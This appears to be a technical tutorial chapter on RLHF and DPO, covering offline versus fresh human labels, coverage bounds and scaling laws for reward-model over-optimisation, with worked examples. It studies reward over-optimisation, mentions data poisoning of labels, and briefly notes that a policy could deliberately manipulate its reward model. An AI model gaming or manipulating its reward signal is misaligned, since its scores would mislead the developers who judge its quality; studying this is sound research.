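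That objection is the main point of disagreement. If the reward model scored every response exactly as labellers would, it could replace them, and the age of the labels would hardly matter. But InstructGPT's reward models predicted only about 72% of labellers' choices, even on the kinds of response that labellers had already compared. Training changes the policy's responses, and whether the reward model remains accurate on the new ones has to be tested. A definition that treats the reward model as the environment assumes that it does.

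Sun describes RLHF as online inverse reinforcement learning with offline data. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of behavior and then trains a policy on it. Sun argues that on-policy sampling relieves a problem of offline learning, where a trained policy gets into situations that its training data did not contain. The argument draws on two theorems about learning from an expert. Suppose a policy errs at a rate ε in the situations it trained on. If it trained only on the expert's situations, the best general bound on its expected mistakes over T steps grows as T²ε, since one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes. If it trained on the situations it gets into itself, the bound grows only as Tε. For a response of 200 tokens, the T²ε term is 200 times the Tε term.

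However, Sun also states that the better bound requires an expert who can give the right action in the situations the learner itself reaches. In RLHF, that would require fresh labels or a reward model as good as fresh labels. A fixed reward model does let the policy train on its own responses, which is a real gain, but those responses may be unlike the data the reward model was trained on.

### How DPO does without a separate reward model

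Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses stored responses as well as offline labels. It has the same objective as RLHF but trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

This formula gives the policy that goes with a reward. DPO inverts it, to give the reward that goes with a policy. Taking logarithms yields

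log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x),

and solving for the reward yields

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The reward of a response is therefore β times the logarithm of how much more probable the best policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term is a problem in itself, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a real language model. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference the term cancels:

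r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ).

The three-response example in the previous section shows this. The scores were 0, 1 and 2, and at β = 1 the best policy changed the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 (computed before rounding the probabilities). Each equals the original score minus 1.03, the logarithm of Z. The gaps between the scores are unchanged, so anyone who knows both sets of probabilities can recover everything about the scores that affects a comparison.

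Applying σ to this difference gives the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l. Nobody knows the best policy π*, so the last step puts the policy in training, π, in its place and adjusts it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with β times the log ratio in place of the score, so the policy serves as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution does not restrict which preferences the model can express. As long as the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function can be replaced by one of this form that implies the same preferences and the same best policy.

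This example computes the loss for one pair with β = 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default. The probability of a whole response is tiny, so the code works with its logarithm. The example uses the following hypothetical values from partway through training.

| | Log probability, reference model | Log probability, policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Other response | −38 | −41 | −3 |

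The difference between the two changes is 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5. The model therefore assigns the labeller's choice a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.47. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. The difference would have to be 20 for the probability of the labeller's choice to reach 0.88.

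Each step of training raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The update has the same weight as in reward model training, multiplied by β, which here gives 0.1 × 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the policy's log probabilities had been −44 and −45, the changes would have been −2 and −7 and the loss would still have been 0.47, even though the preferred response would have become less probable than it was at the start. The lost probability would have gone to other responses, perhaps including some that appear nowhere in the data, and the loss for this pair does not depend on how good those responses are.

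DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because it needs two models instead of four and the policy generates no responses during training. Since the responses are stored and the reference model is frozen, the code can compute the reference probabilities once and save them. However, DPO can learn only from prompts that have labelled responses, while PPO can also use prompts without labels, as it did for InstructGPT and in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on summarising Reddit posts. Both methods have the same best policy in theory, but with limited data and imperfect training they can arrive at different ones.

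### Four ways of combining labels and responses

The table places four methods by the two properties and adds the names that authors commonly give them.

| Method | Human labels | Responses the policy trains on | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Offline | Stored | Offline |
| PPO on a fixed reward model | Offline | New, from the current policy | Online or offline |
| Repeated rounds of labelling | Fresh at each round, fixed in between | New throughout with PPO; renewed each round with DPO | Iterative, online or hybrid |
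| Continuous labelling | Fresh throughout | New, from the current policy | Online |

Repeated and continuous labelling differ in how often the policy changes. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) contrasts a sequential setting, in which the policy changes after every comparison, with one in which it changes only after a very large batch. The paper uses large batches because updating a language model takes a lot of compute. Labels and stored responses gradually go out of date during such a round, so a method with few rounds behaves more like an offline one. "Hybrid" usually means that developers start from an existing dataset and add to it, as in *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025).

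Fresh labels can also cover responses that the current policy did not write. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a procedure in which the current policy writes both responses in a pair. In the version that Weng and colleagues describe, the current policy writes one and another policy writes the other. A developer might do this to have people judge responses that the current policy would rarely produce.

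The timing of the labels affects how an algorithm should treat uncertainty. Chi and colleagues add a term to the usual loss, and its sign depends on whether labels are collected during training or beforehand. With fresh labels, the term favours reward estimates under which some policy could do very well. If those estimates are too optimistic, the policy will try the overrated responses and people will mark them down. With offline labels nobody will correct the mistake, so the sign is reversed to favour cautious estimates. PPO on a fixed reward model counts as offline here, as DPO does, because people don't label the new responses it generates.

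### Hard cases

Whether labels count as offline can depend on whether one is describing a single training run or the whole project. Suppose developers train a policy, have labellers compare its responses, add these comparisons to the old ones, and then discard the policy and train another from the original reference model. The labels are offline for the second run because they all existed before it began, but not for the project, because the first policy determined what people judged in the second round. Restarting from the reference model does not make the project offline. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* defines every update in the online procedure relative to the original policy, not the latest one. InstructGPT is a mild example, since some of its comparisons came from PPO policies. Its final run used offline labels, but not all of them compared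 responses from the model it started from.

Feedback from an AI judge is harder to classify. Suppose a company writes rules for good answers in January, and in March a language model applies them to pairs of responses that the policy has just written. The data look exactly like fresh labels, and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* counts them as online feedback, whether the judge is a person or a larger language model. But people contributed nothing after January, so under the definitions used here this is on-policy sampling without fresh human labels, in the same row as PPO on a fixed reward model. The judge may handle unfamiliar responses much better than a small reward model would, but if it misapplies a rule, no person corrects it during training. If the company's staff read the March responses and rewrite the rules, they add new human information, even though nobody has compared two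 responses.

Xiong and colleagues mention a further variant, from Yuan and others in 2024, in which the language model being trained also judges its own responses. The reward then changes as the policy changes, even though people provide no new judgements.

In stored thumbs-up data from an older chatbot, both the labels and the responses are offline, even though users supplied the ratings through an online service. A thumbs-up shows only that a user liked one response, whereas the DPO loss needs two responses to the same prompt. A developer could instead fit a reward model to the ratings and use it to score new responses from the current policy, in which case only the labels would be offline. For the labels to be online too, users would have to rate the current policy's responses, and the developer would have to train the policy on those ratings. Sun suggested in 2023 that OpenAI should be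 able to do this with users' feedback on ChatGPT.

A program can often check the answer to a math problem. A developer stores the problem with its solution, say 42. The policy generates an attempt, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is 42 and 0 otherwise. This is on-policy sampling, and it would count as online under the test in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, since the feedback arrives in real time. Calling the labels offline or fresh would make little sense, because nobody has expressed a preference.

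The answer-checking program is as fixed as a trained reward model, and people supplied the correct answer in advance. But a reward model is estimated from a sample of responses and may be wrong about responses unlike those in the sample, while the program applies the same rule to any attempt, and the correct answer stays the same. A fixed reward is therefore a weakness only when its accuracy depends on which responses people happened to compare. Programs can still reward the wrong thing, since one that checks only the final answer will reward a correct guess after faulty reasoning. Training on checked answers does not require on-policy sampling either, since a developer can pair correct stored attempts with incorrect ones and train on the pairs with DPO.

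### Why offline labels are common

Labels are expensive, so Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons. Sun describes RLHF as a naturally online problem that developers turn into an offline one because keeping people in the loop costs too much. Once fitted, a reward model can score any number of responses at no further labelling cost.

Collecting fresh labels also delays training. If people had judged InstructGPT's 256,000 training responses in pairs, at three minutes a pair, each round of 512 responses would have contained 256 pairs and taken 40 labellers about 19 minutes. Over about 500 rounds, training would have paused for some 160 hours, or four working weeks. Larger and less frequent batches shorten the interruptions, but the labels are older. Mukherjee and colleagues note that offline RLHF is the usual choice when labellers are not available in real time.

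A fixed dataset makes experiments easier to repeat and compare. Rafailov and colleagues trained both DPO and PPO on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and others had collected, so different labels could not explain any difference in the results. When labels are collected fresh, each algorithm produces its own responses and therefore its own dataset. A team repeating the experiment also has to hire labellers again, and they may judge differently.

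Research groups without labellers can also reuse public datasets. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each ending in two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. An unidentified large language model had written the responses, and no supervised version of it was available to serve as the reference model. The researchers therefore fine-tuned another pretrained model on the preferred responses as a substitute. This was intended to reduce the mismatch between the data and the reference model, but it could not eliminate it. The policy began as a much smaller model than the one that had written the responses.

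Developers can inspect offline labels before any policy learns from them. They can measure how often labellers agree, remove personal information, and look for labeller habits such as a preference for hedged answers. They can also look for data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately plants bad examples. Weng and colleagues list it among the sources of corrupted labels. With continuous labelling, a bad batch may change the policy before anyone notices. But if the trained policy writes kinds of responses that no labeller compared, inspecting the dataset won't show how people would have judged them.

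## Coverage: what a fixed set of comparisons can establish

The reward model extends patterns from the comparisons to score responses that no labeller saw. As training moves the policy away from the responses that people compared, the result depends increasingly on scores that nobody has checked.

### How one wrong score can spoil a policy

The earlier example had three responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose there is also a fourth, D, with a reference probability of 0.001, and that the other probabilities are slightly lower as a result. No labeller has compared D with anything. This is normal, since a labeller who ranks nine responses from the reference model has less than a 1% chance of seeing D. D's true reward is −2, but the reward model gives it a score of 8. The other scores are correct.

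At β = 1, the best policy for these scores is as follows.

| Response | True reward | Score | Reference probability | Reference probability × exp(score) | Policy probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.4995 | 0.50 | 8.7% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.2997 | 0.81 | 14.1% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.1998 | 1.48 | 25.6% |
| D | −2 | 8 | 0.0010 | 2.98 | 51.6% |

The policy now produces D about half the time. Its average score is 4.8, but its average true reward is about −0.4. The reference model averages 0.7, and without the error the trained policy would have averaged 1.35. Training has made the model worse, although the score suggests a large improvement.

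A stronger KL penalty would limit the damage. At β = 2, D would have a probability of only 3.4% and the average true reward would be 0.92, still higher than the reference model's.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem. On responses from the reference model, the scores have a mean squared error of only 0.1, because the one bad score, which is off by 10, has a weight of a thousandth in the average.

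### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

Coverage measures how far such an error can grow. Let μ(y | x) be the probability that the data collection produces response y to prompt x. The coverage constant of a policy π is the largest ratio between the two probabilities:

C = max over x and y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x).

A small C means good coverage. The constant is useful because it converts an average over the data into a limit on the average over the policy's responses. For any error e(y) that is never negative,

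Σ_y π(y | x) e(y) = Σ_y μ(y | x) × [ π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ] × e(y) ≤ C × Σ_y μ(y | x) e(y).

In the example, with μ equal to the reference model, C is about 516 because training makes D about 516 times as likely. The mean squared error therefore rises from 0.1 on the reference model's responses to about 52 on the trained policy's.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish two conditions. Global coverage means that the same constant holds for every possible policy. Some policy puts all its probability on the response that the data are least likely to contain, so the constant must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability, or 1,000 in the example. With N possible responses, the least likely has a probability of at most 1/N, so the constant is at least N. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible 200-token responses.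 A language model normally gives each a tiny probability, so the constant is finite but too large to give a useful guarantee.

Local coverage requires a constant only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. It excludes policies that training should never reach, so the constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

### Why RLHF with a KL penalty needs only local coverage

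Song and colleagues compare DPO with RLHF that samples new responses but keeps a fixed reward model. Both methods use the same offline labels. For RLHF, the argument has five premises:

1. Labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward that has an upper and a lower limit.
2. The responses they compare come from the reference model.
3. The learned scores have a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference model's responses.
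4. The learned scores always lie between −R′ and R′.
5. Reinforcement learning finds the policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty.

The reference model pays no KL penalty. The trained policy maximises the objective, so its average score minus its penalty must be at least the reference model's average score. Two average scores can differ by at most 2R′, so the penalty, β times the divergence, cannot exceed 2R′. The trained policy therefore has

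D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′ / β.

Only policies within this distance matter, so local coverage is enough. Song and colleagues then use the coverage ratio to bound the reward model's error under the trained and ideal policies in terms of its error on the data. They conclude that the trained policy's true reward minus KL penalty falls short of the ideal policy's by at most the order of C√ε.

Estimating the KL divergence requires new samples because it is an average over the policy's own responses. If the policy shifts probability to a response outside the dataset, its samples will eventually include that response, and the penalty will reflect the shift. A penalty calculated only on stored responses may not change when this happens.

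The guarantee can still be very weak. With scores between −5 and 5 and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the limit on the divergence is 500. Even a policy with a small divergence can be far more likely than the reference model to produce certain responses, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. If a policy gives 1% of its probability to a response that the reference model produces 22,000 times less often, that response adds only 0.01 × ln 22,000, or about 0.1, to the divergence.

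The four-response example satisfies all five premises, and the trained policy is still worse than the reference model. This does not contradict the theorem, because with C = 516 and ε = 0.1, C√ε is about 163, well above the actual shortfall of 4.4. Local coverage guarantees a small shortfall only if C is small enough, and the reward model accurate enough, to make C√ε small.

A weaker condition requires the data to cover only one good target policy. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove that this is enough for a pessimistic method, which gives lower scores to responses whose rewards are uncertain. Song and colleagues think that method requires too much computation for language models, and they conjecture that a KL penalty cannot replace it.

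### Why DPO needs global coverage

DPO has no separate reward model whose scores developers can cap. Its implicit reward is β log(π / π_ref), which can grow without bound on a response that never appears in the data. Song and colleagues prove that if global coverage holds, DPO's shortfall is at most of the order of C√ε, where C is the global coverage constant rather than the local one. They also give a counterexample showing that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage.

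Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference model never produces the third. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and the policy's implicit rewards for the first two responses are each too low by 0.01. The probability of each is then exp(−0.01/0.1) = 0.905 times what it should be, so the third response must receive the remaining 9.5%. Its reference probability is zero, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, even though the implicit rewards are almost perfect on every response in the data.

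RLHF could fail in the same way if its reward model gave the third response an unlimited score. Song and colleagues consider that unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise scores. The proven difference between the two methods therefore depends on both the fourth premise and the new samples.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output the policy in the counterexample. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, which is correct because both are too low by the same amount. The faulty policy therefore has the same loss as the ideal one, so the loss function doesn't rule it out. Which of them training reaches depends on the starting point, the optimiser and how the network links the probabilities of different responses. The counterexample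 covers none of these, so it shows that the data allow the faulty policy, but not how often DPO goes wrong.

### Adding new samples to DPO

If DPO's weakness is that nothing controls its policy outside the dataset, a KL penalty on new samples should help. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on stored comparisons. It also samples responses from the current policy and uses them, without labelling or scoring them, to penalise divergence from the reference model.

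They trained two sizes of Pythia, an openly available language model, on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
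| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The lower divergence is expected because HyPO penalises it directly. The higher win rate is better evidence for the theory, though the smaller model's gain of about 4 points is less than twice the standard deviation between runs. In a second test, the researchers trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat data. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses to single instructions, the length-adjusted win rate was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO.

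HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on the summaries. Song and colleagues infer from this that their theory may not explain all of PPO's advantage, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one. In 2024, Yunhao Tang and others tested several explanations experimentally and attributed the advantage to on-policy sampling.

### What an offline method can aim for

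Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, ask which policy a method like DPO could be expected to reach. One natural ideal is the Nash equilibrium, a policy whose responses win at least half the time against any other policy's. It exists even when people's preferences are cyclic. Earlier work had shown that methods like DPO cannot reach it in general, so Agarwal and colleagues use a weaker benchmark, π*, the policy that minimises the expected loss for every possible pair of responses at once. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, π* for DPO is the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

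Suppose that a trained policy's loss exceeds that of π* by δ. Then, averaged over prompts,

D_KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(δ/c) + √(Cδ/c) + (e^R / 2) × Cδ/c.

Here c measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and R limits the differences between log probability ratios. C concerns only the benchmark policy. This is consistent with the claim that DPO needs global coverage, because the finite R excludes the infinite ratios of the counterexample and because the divergence runs in the opposite direction. In the counterexample, the divergence of the faulty policy from the ideal one is infinite, while the divergence of the ideal policy from the faulty one is 0.1.

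When R is finite, the theorem's bound includes a factor of e^R. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on Reddit summaries with DPO and with IPO, a variant that uses a squared loss. At the end of training, they estimated R at 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The factor e^R is therefore about 5 × 10³¹ for DPO, which makes the bound useless, and about 108 for IPO. The results matched the direction of the theory. The DPO model's summaries improved for about 2,000 steps and then became much worse, while the IPO model's improved about as fast and stayed good.

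More comparisons help, but poor coverage makes them less informative. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove that any method that learns from n comparisons of the initial policy's responses has a worst-case error in the policy's parameters of at least the order of √(C/n). A developer would therefore need about 1,000 times as many comparisons with C = 1,000 as with C = 1 to reach the same accuracy. In that worst case, the initial policy almost always gives the same response, so labellers rarely see the alternatives.

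This limit also applies to RLHF with a fixed reward model, because new responses without new labels add no information about people's preferences. If another language model wrote the compared responses, as in the public dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, the limit depends on that model's coverage.

### Separating reward shift from other errors

Developers usually measure a policy by its average score on a sample of responses. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, limit the gap between such a measurement and the true objective by the sum of three errors:

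- **Sampling error** comes from testing a limited number of prompts and responses, and shrinks as developers test more.
- **Reward shift error** comes from using the reward model on responses unlike its training data.
- **KL clipping error** arises if the code caps extreme log probability ratios to keep training stable. It does not shrink with more testing.

The reward shift error is at most the reward model's root mean squared error on its training distribution times a coverage coefficient. For a single prompt, that coefficient is √( Σ_y π(y | x)² / μ(y | x) ). It combines all the probability ratios instead of taking only the largest, so it is usually much smaller than C. In the four-response example, the coefficient is 16.3, and multiplying it by the root mean squared error, √0.1, gives a limit of about 5.2. The actual gap, between an average score of 4.8 and an average true reward of −0.4,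 is also about 5.2. The limit is almost exact because nearly all the error is on the response whose probability rose most.

Sampling a million more responses from this policy would measure its average score of 4.8 more precisely, but would leave the gap of 5.2 unchanged. To reduce the gap, developers need a more accurate reward model or comparisons of responses closer to those the policy now writes. Tang and colleagues do not work out how many labels this would take. The error in their formula is also hard to measure, since comparisons never show the true reward.

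The coverage coefficient can be further divided into a part for prompts and a part for responses. Suppose that legal questions made up 5% of the labelled prompts but make up half of the prompts in use, with the mix otherwise unchanged. The prompt part is then √(0.05 × 10² + 0.95 × 0.526²), or about 2.3, where 10 and 0.526 are the ratios of each group's share in use to its share in the labelled data. Even if the policy had not changed, the reward model's error could be up to 2.3 times as large in use as on the labelled data. A KL penalty cannot correct this, because it controls only the responses.

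### When preferences or models do not fit the theory

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, by equal majorities. If the dataset compares only A with B and B with C, the model scores A highest and C lowest, although most people prefer C to A. If the dataset has equal numbers of all three pairs, the best fit gives the responses equal scores. Both datasets include all three responses, so the scores depend on which pairs labellers compare as well as on which responses they see.

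The theory also assumes that the models can represent what they need to learn. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can fail when they can't, even with good coverage and unlimited data. Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that produces each equally often, so the global coverage constant is only 3. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It cannot make the first response more probable without making the best response, the second, less probable.

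Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. People prefer the first, so DPO raises θ. At β = 2, θ settles near 0.5, where the probability of the best response has fallen from 33% to 19% and the average true reward from 2 to 1.88. If most comparisons had been between the first and second responses, DPO would have lowered θ and improved the policy. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO. Song and colleagues prove that it is sufficient if the implicit rewards are accurate on the data, but no value of θ makes them accurate here. A language model has billions of parameters, so it is far less restricted, but it cannot represent every possible policy either.

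*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO when data are unlimited and optimisation is exact, but the reward model or the policy has limited capacity. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the ideal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it does not use a reward model. If both are too limited, either method can do better. The paper cites InstructGPT, whose reward model was much smaller than its largest policy, as a case where the two differ greatly in capacity.

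RLHF can have another advantage over DPO when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. Ignoring constants, DPO's error after n comparisons is at least d/n, while a reward model fitted to use few features reaches k log(d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these errors are 1,000/n and about 69/n.

### Generalising to responses that nobody compared

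A coverage constant defined as a ratio of probabilities does not account for similarity between responses, so it becomes infinite when a response never occurs in the data. But reward models and policies are neural networks, which generalize from one response to similar ones. This is sometimes enough to judge a response that no labeller has seen.

In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The true reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. Suppose labellers compare only the first two responses. Their choices show that moving half a unit from the first feature to the second adds 4.5 to the reward. The same change turns the second response into the third, so a model given the features can infer that the unseen third response is the best.

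For such cases, Agarwal and colleagues define coverage by errors instead of probabilities. They require that any reward function in the model's class that is nearly right on the data also be nearly right on the benchmark policy's responses. Kim and colleagues likewise measure coverage by features, and note that their constant can be far smaller than the largest probability ratio. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that data rarely span every feature in high-dimensional problems, so even feature coverage may be incomplete. They prove that a policy trained on n prompts can still approach the best one at a rate of about 1/√n if the uncovered part shrinks as the data grow. However, their proof assumes the learner has the true rewards, so it does not account for errors in a reward model fitted to comparisons.

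Song and colleagues tested generalisation in two small simulations. In the first, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the 10,000 comparisons covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. Both reinforcement learning and DPO made the best response more probable, even as the preferred responses in the data became less probable. In the second, 500 responses shared no features, and the data covered half of them. DPO again raised the probability of unseen responses, but it had no information about which of them were good.

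A real reward model probably does some of both. It may correctly penalise a factual error in a kind of answer that no labeller saw, and still overrate an answer that resembles good ones only in tone. Coverage constants cannot show which is more common among a particular policy's responses, so developers have to ask people to judge some of those responses.

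## Over-optimising a fixed reward model

A policy is over-optimised when further training still raises the reward model's score but makes the responses worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Over-optimisation can happen even when the reward model is accurate on average. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and stronger optimisation for high scores produces more overrated responses.

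### How optimisation selects errors

Over-optimisation can occur without any training, as in best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Of the four responses from the previous section, A, B and C have correct scores of 0, 1 and 2, while the rare response D scores 8 although its true reward is −2.

| Responses sampled (n) | Chance of choosing D | Average score | Average true reward |
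|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.95 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.57 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.79 | −0.53 |

Increasing n up to about ten samples mostly replaces A and B with C, which is a real improvement. By a hundred samples, C is almost always available, so only D can raise the score further.

Ordinary noise would not produce the fall. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that if a response scores s above the average, its expected quality is above average by

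s × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) ).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is error, but quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse among the highest-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because optimisation moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

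### What labellers thought of over-optimised summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave an early demonstration of over-optimisation with human judges. They used PPO to train several policies to summarise Reddit posts against the same reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posts' authors had written.

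Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers liked them less and less compared with what the reward model predicted. Eventually the predictions were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

This experiment used an early version of the reward model, but later versions could detect subtle errors. When the researchers swapped the participants' roles in a summary, so that it described the wrong person as doing something, the largest reward model they tested this way still scored the correct summary higher 97.2% of the time. Such tests use responses that people wrote or edited, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the responses that the reward model overrates most.

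### Measuring the curve with a simulated labeller

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and defined its score as the true quality of a response. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

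They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling the divergence has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. Roughly, a is the rate of improvement at the start, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it.

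Take a = 1 and b = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula. The slope is 1 − 0.2d, which reaches zero at d = 5, where the gain is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. Beyond that point the gain shrinks, and at d = 10 it is back to zero, so the policy is no better than at the start. Halving b to 0.05 moves the peak to d = 10 and doubles its height to 5. (These round numbers only illustrate the shape. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion samples.)

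The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, rather than twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls to zero when d is 7.4.

The researchers chose both formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. However, they settled on the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

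Larger proxies were more robust. With a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 training comparisons, the coefficient b fell smoothly for both methods as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly depended on the proxy's size, so the early gains were similar, and larger proxies mainly delayed the decline and made it less steep.

More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve it.

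Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not over-optimise more. Their 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. They tested only these two sizes, and they warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow these curves.

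Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score attainable with a proxy grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by a factor of only 1.4 over that 500-fold range.

Aouad and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the qualities of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of N draws is, on average, about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so a policy can do no better with them than the best of those 2M. This leaves out the way real reward models generalise from one response to another, but the formula still fitted the experiments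 well. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

In both studies the gold model is also a language model, and in Gao and colleagues' study it has the same architecture as the proxies. It may therefore share some of their errors, which would not show up as a gap between the two scores. Over-optimisation measured against human judgements could be worse than these curves suggest.

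### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO deteriorates in much the same way, even though it trains the policy directly on comparisons and has no separate reward model to over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO (the squared-loss variant) and SLiC, which stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each method, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

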